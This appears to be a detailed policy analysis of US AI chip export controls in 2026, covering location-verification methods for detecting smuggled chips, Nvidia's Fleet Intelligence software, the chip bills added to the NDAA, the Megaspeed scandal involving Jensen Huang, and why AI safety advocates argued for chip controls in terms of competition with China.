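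Delay-based verification works only when a chip is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. The Super Micro servers were supposedly in storage when the inspector came. A determined adversary may also be able to distort the measurements or compromise the landmark servers. The result can be trusted only if the chip's key, its firmware and the landmark network are trustworthy.

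### Ten methods compared

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay-based verification with nine other methods that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could implement within about a year. A high effectiveness rating means that even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the method difficult to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and a low rating means that an adversary with moderate resources could.

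| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | | | |
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
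| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| **Who has them** | | | |
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of know-your-customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| **What they are for** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
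| Audits of the compute that cloud providers supply | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. Two of the three methods rated high are new to export controls, so nobody has tried them against real smugglers. The third is on-site inspection, which, if the indictment is right, failed to reveal the missing servers in the Super Micro case. Its high rating therefore holds only if inspectors work carefully.

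One proposal is random return requests. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check them and send them back. The deadline would make it difficult to retrieve a smuggled chip from another country in time.

A fairly small random sample can reveal a large diversion, but is much less likely to reveal a small one. Suppose a company has sold 10 percent of its 10,000 chips to China, and BIS asks to see 30 chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are still there is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent, so BIS has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has sold only 1 percent, that chance falls to about a quarter.

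The burden on an honest company would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a data center with 2,000 chips would already remove about nine a year. BIS would have more to do. It would need a central register of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

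Audits of cloud providers cover rented computing power, which a location check would miss. Auditors would estimate each customer's total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used, and the running time. For example, a customer running 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would perform about 10²⁴ operations. The remote access rule limits total processing performance (TPP), not computation over time, so under that rule auditors would mainly need to check how many chips a customer has available.

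Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods. Delay-based checks could run continuously, a suspicious result could lead to a video inspection, and BIS could save site visits for the most serious cases. They also want BIS to accredit private auditors, which it does not do now, to reduce the work for its own staff. They expect the same methods could help monitor international agreements on AI.

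The history of nuclear inspections supports using several kinds of evidence. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It then began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors face a similar problem, since visiting a declared data center does not reveal undeclared ones.

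### Objections to location verification

One objection is that remote verification could make chips less secure. Any function that responds to outside messages gives attackers something to exploit, and a flaw in widely used firmware could affect data centers around the world. A database of chip locations would also be valuable to thieves and hostile militaries. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 show that data centers can be military targets.

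Supporters can reply that the function is very narrow, because the chip has to sign a number but not reveal customers' data or accept a command to shut down. Avellar and Grunewald propose keeping the part that communicates with landmark servers largely separate from the rest of the chip. The database could record only whether a chip is within its permitted area. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so independent researchers should be able to examine the system before companies have to use it.

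Verifying a chip's location is more feasible than it was a few years ago. Developers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on the technology. Location verification is also much easier to implement than some other proposed chip controls. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to meter or restrict a chip's computations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

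Older chips are harder to cover because a chip that has already been sold needs a firmware update, which a smuggler has no reason to install. Verification would therefore help most with chips sold from now on. Ansari also argues that requiring governance hardware to be tamper-proof is unrealistic, and that it should be enough for tampering to leave evidence. Such evidence would be useful for export controls if BIS has the staff to follow up on it.

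Foreign customers might buy from other suppliers if American chips report their location. Nvidia and AMD made a similar objection to the AI diffusion rule, and here too the risk is small for now but could grow as Huawei and others improve. In return, the government could make licenses easier to get for buyers that accept verification, much as the diffusion rule would have rewarded validated data centers.

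In China, the main concern is hidden access. The country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, to explain the alleged risk of backdoors (secret ways into a system) in the H20. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025, it said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, backdoors or kill switches (ways to disable a system remotely).

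Beijing's distrust of chips with location verification matters less for enforcement than for sales. Location verification is meant to find chips that should not be in China, and buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to choose them by whether Beijing trusts them. But Beijing could use the issue to steer Chinese companies toward Huawei, as it already does by limiting purchases of the H200, and to warn other countries against American chips. Publishing the design for anyone to inspect would help persuade undecided buyers, but probably not a government that already wants to replace Nvidia.

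### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional tool for managing data centers. The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on temperature, power, faults and use to an online service run by Nvidia. Nvidia offers the software for free and publishes the program's source code. The program can read a server's settings but not change them.

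The service can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. The check runs daily or on request. It works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the H100 and H200, which the Super Micro indictment covers.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from data about the hardware and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's technical introduction does not explain how the software does this or how precise the estimate is. Outsiders can read the program that runs on the customer's server, but that alone does not let them judge how reliable the estimate is.

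Nvidia's monitoring software was of little use against smuggling because it was optional. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator could decline to take part. In 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted to become official partners, which brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Companies that did not want to become partners could still refuse the software.

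On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to continue checking customer sites after delivery and created a chief compliance officer position that will report to Huang and the board.

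The software covered more than 100,000 data center chips at the time. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted by Epoch AI, a total that includes other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. The new requirement should increase coverage considerably, but it is unclear how quickly. Infobae notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or which generations of chips it will cover. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty.

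The announcement covers foreign neoclouds but not other foreign buyers, such as research institutes, manufacturers or resellers. C4ADS found that some restricted chips reached China through research projects and shell companies. A buyer that never intends to install its chips would not install the software either. Nvidia could still identify missing chips by comparing the chips it had sold with those that report to the service. For chips sold through server makers and distributors, it would also need their sales records.

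Nvidia would also have to act against its own customers. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. But Nvidia loses revenue when it cuts off a large buyer, so BIS would need access to the results to be sure that Nvidia follows up on them. Nvidia can also relax a company policy at any time. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make location verification a legal requirement for exported chips.

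## The chip bills in Congress

Nvidia can drop its tracking requirement at any time, and BIS can loosen its license policy for China again as quickly as it did in January 2026. Several bills in Congress would write limits on chip exports into law. Their sponsors have mostly tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress passes that defense bill every year.

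House and Senate negotiators dropped a chip bill from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in 2025. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to agree, reportedly accepted the inclusion of three chip bills in the new NDAA. The final text was not yet public on December 4.

| Bill | What it would do | Main sponsors | Progress by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
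| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first claim on advanced chips before sales to China | Jim Banks (R) | Passed the Senate in 2025; negotiators removed it from the final NDAA |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China and have Congress review licenses for weaker ones | Brian Mast (R) in the House; Banks and Elizabeth Warren (D) in the Senate | House committee approved it 42–2; reportedly accepted for the NDAA |
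| Chip Security Act | Require location verification for exported chips | Bill Huizenga (R) | House committee approved it 42–0; reportedly accepted for the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and press allies to do the same | Pete Ricketts (R) and Andy Kim (D) in the Senate | House committee approved a version; reportedly accepted for the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control rented computing power | Mike Lawler (R) | Passed the House |
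| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay people who report illegal exports | Mark Warner (D) and Mike Rounds (R) | Passed the Senate unanimously on May 20, 2026 |

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Senator Banks of Indiana, who supported the bill, argued that when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that goes to China is one that an American company has to wait for.

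The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, but the final defense bill left it out after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Weeks later, in January, the administration used part of the idea in its own rule on the H200, which caps exports at half of American sales and forbids delays to American orders. Senator Banks claims credit for this. But BIS can repeal the rule without Congress, and the rule relies on exporters to certify that they have met its conditions.

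Banks brought up the defeat when Huang testified on December 3, 2026. Huang had just said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill that would have required this, according to Eastland. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The bill divides data center chips into two groups. BIS could license "covered" chips for China only after Congress had time to review the license, and BIS would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip.

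The Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced on April 30, uses TPP for most of its thresholds. A chip is covered if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if it exceeds one of several lower limits that also depend on performance density or memory bandwidth. It is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, the same figure as in the January rule.

The bill treats new chips more strictly than old ones. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, is restricted if it exceeds the ordinary limits on processing power. The stricter rule is meant to stop companies from designing chips that fall just under the higher limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the 2023 rules.

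| Chip | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Probably covered | Low TPP, but fast memory |
| Nvidia H200 | Covered | TPP of 15,832; on the market before 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | Covered | TPP of 20,919; on the market before 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | Restricted | TPP of 36,000 |
| A new data center chip with a TPP of 5,000, first marketed in 2027 | Restricted | New, and above 4,800 |

Nvidia could therefore apply to sell the H200 in China but not a new chip with a third of its computing power.

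For each license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. It would have to name the buyer, the quantity and the conditions, and certify several things:

- The buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and will not do so. BIS must be able to verify and enforce this.
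- The sale will not make chips harder for Americans to get.
- The sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

The certification about the buyer may matter more than the review period. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. It is hard to see how BIS could honestly certify that Tencent has never indirectly supported China's military. The certification about computing power is vaguer, because any large sale to China narrows the American lead a little.

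In the House version, Congress could also block a sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The comparison is accurate, but members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

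Khawam argues that the arms sales process works mainly through informal pressure. The State Department shows planned sales to the committees in advance and usually waits if a senior member objects. The chip process would have a similar effect only if BIS did the same. The committees would also be busy, since BIS expected about two more applications a week under the January rule.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would also help American cloud companies by letting a "trusted United States person" ship chips without a license to its own data centers outside the countries of concern. The company would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access, keep most of its computing power in the United States, and undergo yearly audits or attest that it complied. The AI diffusion rule had offered similar terms. If this provision is in the final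 text, it will restore some of the security standards that BIS revoked in November, but only for companies that want the exemption.

### How long the ban would last

News reports differ on how long the ban on the most advanced chips would last. Lau and colleagues describe the version that lawmakers circulated in November as a permanent ban, while Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months.

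The bill affirms Trump's existing prohibition and extends it for 18 months, according to the official summary in Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Senators had shortened the ban from two years, according to a July news report that Banks reposted, Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

The April text suggests why "permanent" and "at least 18 months" could describe similar provisions. Under that text, BIS could not change the definition of a restricted chip until 24 months after the Commerce Department had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could then raise the thresholds if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change did not harm national security. Such a ban has no end date, but BIS can remove chips from it after the waiting period. If the final text keeps this design with a shorter wait, "at least 18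 months" is the better description.

An 18-month period starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, before Trump leaves office. The period could start later if its start date depends on the strategy.

Senators may have softened the bill in other ways too. The April text would cancel every existing license for covered chips to China, including the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, and freeze new ones until two weeks after Congress received the strategy. Banks's July summary doesn't mention the cancellation, the freeze or the joint resolution, and it describes the bill as writing the administration's current controls into law. The December text will show whether Congress is overruling the H200 decision or mostly making it harder for the administration to loosen controls further.

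### The Chip Security Act

Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. The bill aims to make companies verify where their exported chips are, for example through the signals and inspections described in the previous section.

The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act*, which marks changes to the original wording, covers chips in the 3A090 classification, computers that contain them, and products in two related classifications. The Secretary of Commerce could narrow the requirements to products marketed for AI data centers.

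The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" a mechanism for location verification before export. The July draft allows one year and requires only that the chip be "secured by" such a mechanism, which could be any of the following:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- certification by an American company that it still controls all of its chips
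- location checks based on network delay
- another method that the Secretary considers reliable enough.

This makes the bill much easier to carry out, because companies can use it for chips that have no location function. It also makes the result depend on which method Commerce accepts. An audit in which an inspector tests the equipment could reveal a warehouse of replicas, but a careless audit might miss them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software would be an obvious candidate, if outsiders can establish how accurate it is.

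The bill would also require a company with a license or other authorization to tell BIS promptly if it obtains credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with. This would help because a seller that learns its chips have disappeared currently has little reason to report it. It is less clear whether the requirement would cover a seller that needed no license, as with chips sold to most of Europe.

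The draft permits but does not require BIS to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which inspectors now lack. BIS could require license holders to supply the information.

For AI governance, the most interesting part of the original bill directed Commerce to study further mechanisms: ways to prevent tampering, ways to change how smuggled chips function, and "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip performs. With a reliable method of workload verification, a regulator might be able to tell whether someone was using a group of chips to train a large model, which it cannot do with today's export controls.

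The July draft narrowed the purpose of the study by mostly replacing the original wording, unauthorized "use, access, or exploitation" of chips, with "diversion". A study of diversion has less need to consider workloads, and the renumbering suggests that the draft may have dropped workload verification from the list. Commerce could still study it under a general clause that allows any other appropriate method.

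If Commerce found a further mechanism appropriate, the department would have to require it within two years of completing the study. Under the July 2025 deadlines, a law enacted in December 2026 would require location verification by the end of 2027 and any further mechanism by about the end of 2029.

The draft also contains protections for industry. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a set area) or location hardware built into the chip. A factory that makes chips but does not design them would be exempt. Commerce could waive the requirements if enough foreign chips were on the market to undermine the bill's goals. It would first have to try extending US controls to those chips and send Congress a detailed analysis of why this had failed. The waiver addresses the concern that location verification will drive customers to Huawei,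 but it would also give chip companies something to lobby for.

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later substitute for the original text. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives no vote count, but FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. Eastland describes the NDAA version as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the July draft's more flexible approach seems to have survived.

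### The MATCH Act

A ban on chip sales gives China more reason to make its own chips. The MATCH Act is meant to stop China from buying the machines it needs to make them.

Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, and Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced the Senate version on April 8, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the bill would restrict sales of deep ultraviolet lithography systems and advanced etching tools. Deep ultraviolet lithography is an older technology than extreme ultraviolet, but Chinese factories can use it to make fairly advanced chips.

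Existing controls focus on individual factories, so a Chinese company can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to a more advanced one. The MATCH Act would also cover companies and their affiliates, including Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

The bill depends on other countries, since ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. As introduced, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, after which the United States would apply its own through the foreign direct product rule. Supporters see this as a way to close gaps between national rules, but for the Netherlands and Japan it is a threat by Washington to regulate their companies. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

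Equipment makers won one late change. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. According to Eastland, the version for the NDAA lets them do so with US permission. The machines need regular maintenance, so the strength of this provision now depends on how often officials grant permission.

### Rented computing power and whistleblowers

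The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS already restricted such rentals in a November 2026 rule, but lawyers doubt whether existing law supports all of it. A statute could remove that doubt and make the policy harder to reverse.

The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three bills Scott accepted. But Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions against remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported. In July, Nvidia said the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard.

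The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act takes a cheaper approach to enforcement by rewarding whistleblowers. A person who gives BIS original information that leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of what BIS collects. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The maximum civil fine for an illegal $100 million sale is $200 million, so the reward would be $20 million to $60 million if BIS collected the full amount.

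Rewards this large could tempt an employee of a reseller or data center to come forward, and fines cover the program's costs. But BIS has to collect the fines first, which is realistic if the violator is an American server maker and much less so if it is a shell company in Southeast Asia with no assets.

### Who supports the bills

The coalition includes most of the Republicans and Democrats who work on the subject. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act on January 21, 2026, by a vote of 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Three Republicans and three Democrats back the Senate version, from Tom Cotton, a conservative from Arkansas, to Warren.

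All the original House sponsors of Mast's bill were Republicans, and a group of Democrats introduced a rival bill on the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, later cosponsored Mast's bill, as did Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who had backed the rival one (FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act*).

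The members have different reasons for supporting the bills. Mast talks mainly about Chinese weapons. Warren also wants to rein in AI development at home, but she separates the two issues in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). She said that whatever people think of AI regulation, nobody she has met wants China's military to use American AI technology. This makes the coalition large, but its members agree about China rather than about the risks of AI itself.

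The groups that endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act at its launch were just as mixed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists FDD Action, the conservative economic group American Compass, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Some AI developers have also endorsed restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam points out that these companies have a commercial interest too, since their Chinese competitors would use the chips.

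### Who opposes them

Chip companies and parts of the administration have resisted the bills. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" when someone on social media called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on the president's authority. The constitutional objection is fairly weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed.

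Shortly before the committee vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days. Two of the posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the "I" in "AI". The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm, Influenceable, but it did not establish who paid for the posts. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

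The industry's main argument is that the bills would help foreign competitors. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing a 1998 defense bill he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions. He expects customers to avoid American AI chips in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

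Huawei is growing, but its chip count exaggerates its strength. At CloudMatrix's ratio of 384 Huawei chips to 72 Nvidia chips, 572,000 Huawei chips would equal about 107,000 Nvidia Blackwells. The comparison with satellites is also imperfect, because several countries could already build good satellites in 1998, while few companies can make advanced AI chips today. The MATCH Act is meant to keep it that way. The warning about customers applies better to the Chip Security Act, which would affect buyers in friendly countries, than to a ban on sales to China.

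The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, calls the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened this objection on November 30 by announcing that foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking software.

Some critics think the AI OVERWATCH Act does too little. The bill would still let BIS license the H200, while Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips.

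### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

In late 2026, a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive became part of the debate over the bills. The scandal began with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, was a major Nvidia customer.

Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sale list in June 2025. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When senators asked about this, he said Nvidia's own investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not recall when he learned of Teter's decision.

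The main events followed within a month. Lau and colleagues give these dates:

- **October 29, 2026.** The New York Times published a report that Alice Huang, who used to be an executive at Megaspeed, was close to Jensen Huang and that American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese asset.
- **November 7.** The Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.
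- **November 8.** Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang in a message to employees, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation.
- **November 12.** He resigned as the board reportedly prepared to remove him.
- **November 19.** Mast released the records of nearly 880,000 approved chips.
- **November 23.** The board reinstated Huang after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

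The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence remains an allegation. Jensen Huang testified that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, and he told House members that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Teter told two House committees that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job with Nvidia in China. This is Meeks's account of a closed session, and Nvidia declined to comment on it.

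The Commerce Department also came under suspicion. According to the Times, its agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia shares associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

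### Why 2026 went differently

The coalition formed before the scandal. By mid-July 2026, more than three months before the first report about Alice Huang, the House committee had approved versions of all three bills, and senators had reportedly added them to their draft NDAA. The Super Micro indictment in March had already made smuggling a more concrete concern, and the H200 decision had given Congress a policy to react to.

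The GAIN AI Act had support in the Senate but failed in the final negotiations, where a few leaders settle the text and lobbying by the White House and Nvidia carries the most weight. The 2026 final negotiations took place while Huang was answering questions about a suspected spy. Mast's records had just shown how many chips the administration was willing to approve, and Trump had intervened to restore Huang to his job. By then it was much harder for a lawmaker to defend a change that Nvidia wanted.

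After Huang testified in a long closed session on December 1, Mast accused him of "willful blindness". Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said Huang and Teter had shown "a pattern of disregard for national security". Nvidia had meanwhile changed its position and signaled that it was open to government limits on chip exports to American adversaries.

If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, Nvidia cannot be relied on to check its own customers, which strengthens the case for the bills that would require location verification and reporting. The allegations have little bearing on whether BIS should license H200s to Alibaba, since those sales are legal and the buyer is known.

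The bills had also become easier for Trump to accept. He has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, so an 18-month ban would block sales he says he opposes. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January, so opponents could not expect a friendlier Congress if they delayed.

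### Status in early December

Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reported on December 4 that Scott had approved the three bills the day before, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Her sources expected the NDAA to be released as soon as that week and said the chip bills had changed little.

Both chambers still have to pass the NDAA, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A late change to the text is a greater risk to the chip bills than the NDAA failing to pass, because administrations usually ask for changes at this stage. Even a small edit could matter, such as a presidential waiver or a different definition of a restricted chip.

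## Why safety advocates argued from competition with China

Safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Several support the chip bills, and in Washington they have argued for chip controls largely by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China.

Some safety advocates believe a longer American lead would make AI safer, because companies that are well ahead can slow down and be careful without falling behind. Chip controls were also one of the few AI measures with support in both parties after January 2025, and members of Congress were already worried about China. But the safety argument depends on American companies using their lead to slow down, which the controls do not require.

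### The people and money behind the 2022 controls

People who worried about catastrophic AI risk were involved in chip policy well before 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing WIRED, traces key work on the October 2022 controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

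One of them was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In September 2020, he urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on equipment for making advanced chips. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the Biden White House. Chhabra (2025) later testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

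Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND, the research institute that Matheny went on to lead. Open Philanthropy's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. Transformer's article criticizes the idea of a race with China, so it is not favorable to the foundation.

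These connections are good evidence that safety advocates had influence, but not that the government acted because it feared losing control of AI. BIS justified the 2022 controls by citing China's weapons programs and surveillance. Matheny had also served on the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Researchers worried about AI itself could support the same rule as officials worried about China's military.

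The two concerns moved closer together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among policymakers: artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be near, it might arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it might gain lasting dominance. AGI here means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. If all three ideas are right, a lead of a few months could affect both the balance of power and how carefully the first AGI is built. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised both dangers in a single warning days before he left office (Hausenloy, 2025).

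### Whether chip controls were the only option left

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that many safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these measures were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible."

For binding federal measures, this was largely true in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order that January, which ended the duty to report large training runs. New legislation had looked unlikely even before that. Arnold and Toner (2024) observed in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had made little progress. In late 2025, the policy analyst Anton Leicht wrote that the Republican Party had "no AI safety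 senators".

The chip controls were already in force, so their supporters could defend existing rules instead of having to pass new ones. Even so, supporters lost several fights in 2025, including those over the H20, the H200 and the GAIN AI Act.

Safety advocates could also seek state legislation. Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and supported a similar one in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei says the aim is to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. These laws bind American developers directly, which export controls do not. There was also some resistance in Washington to overriding state laws. Leicht recounts that the technology industry's allies in the administration did not fight for a proposed moratorium on such laws in July 2025 once it attracted wide attention and seemed likely to lose.

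More options for federal action appeared in 2026. Amodei says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious cybersecurity risks, made the dangers of AI "undeniable". In his June essay, he called for rules like those for aircraft, which would require outside testing for four kinds of risk and let the government block a dangerous model. In September, the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

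Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats and Republicans started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

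| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Binding on American AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs under Biden's order | Revoked in January 2025 | No longer |
| Chip export controls | In force, with looser terms for some sales to China | Only when they export chips |
| State transparency laws | Passed in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, within each law's scope |
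| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Announced in September 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision in the House | Only if Congress passes it |

From January 2025 until about mid-2026, chip controls were therefore almost the only binding federal measure that safety advocates could defend with bipartisan support. After that, Congress was at least discussing others.

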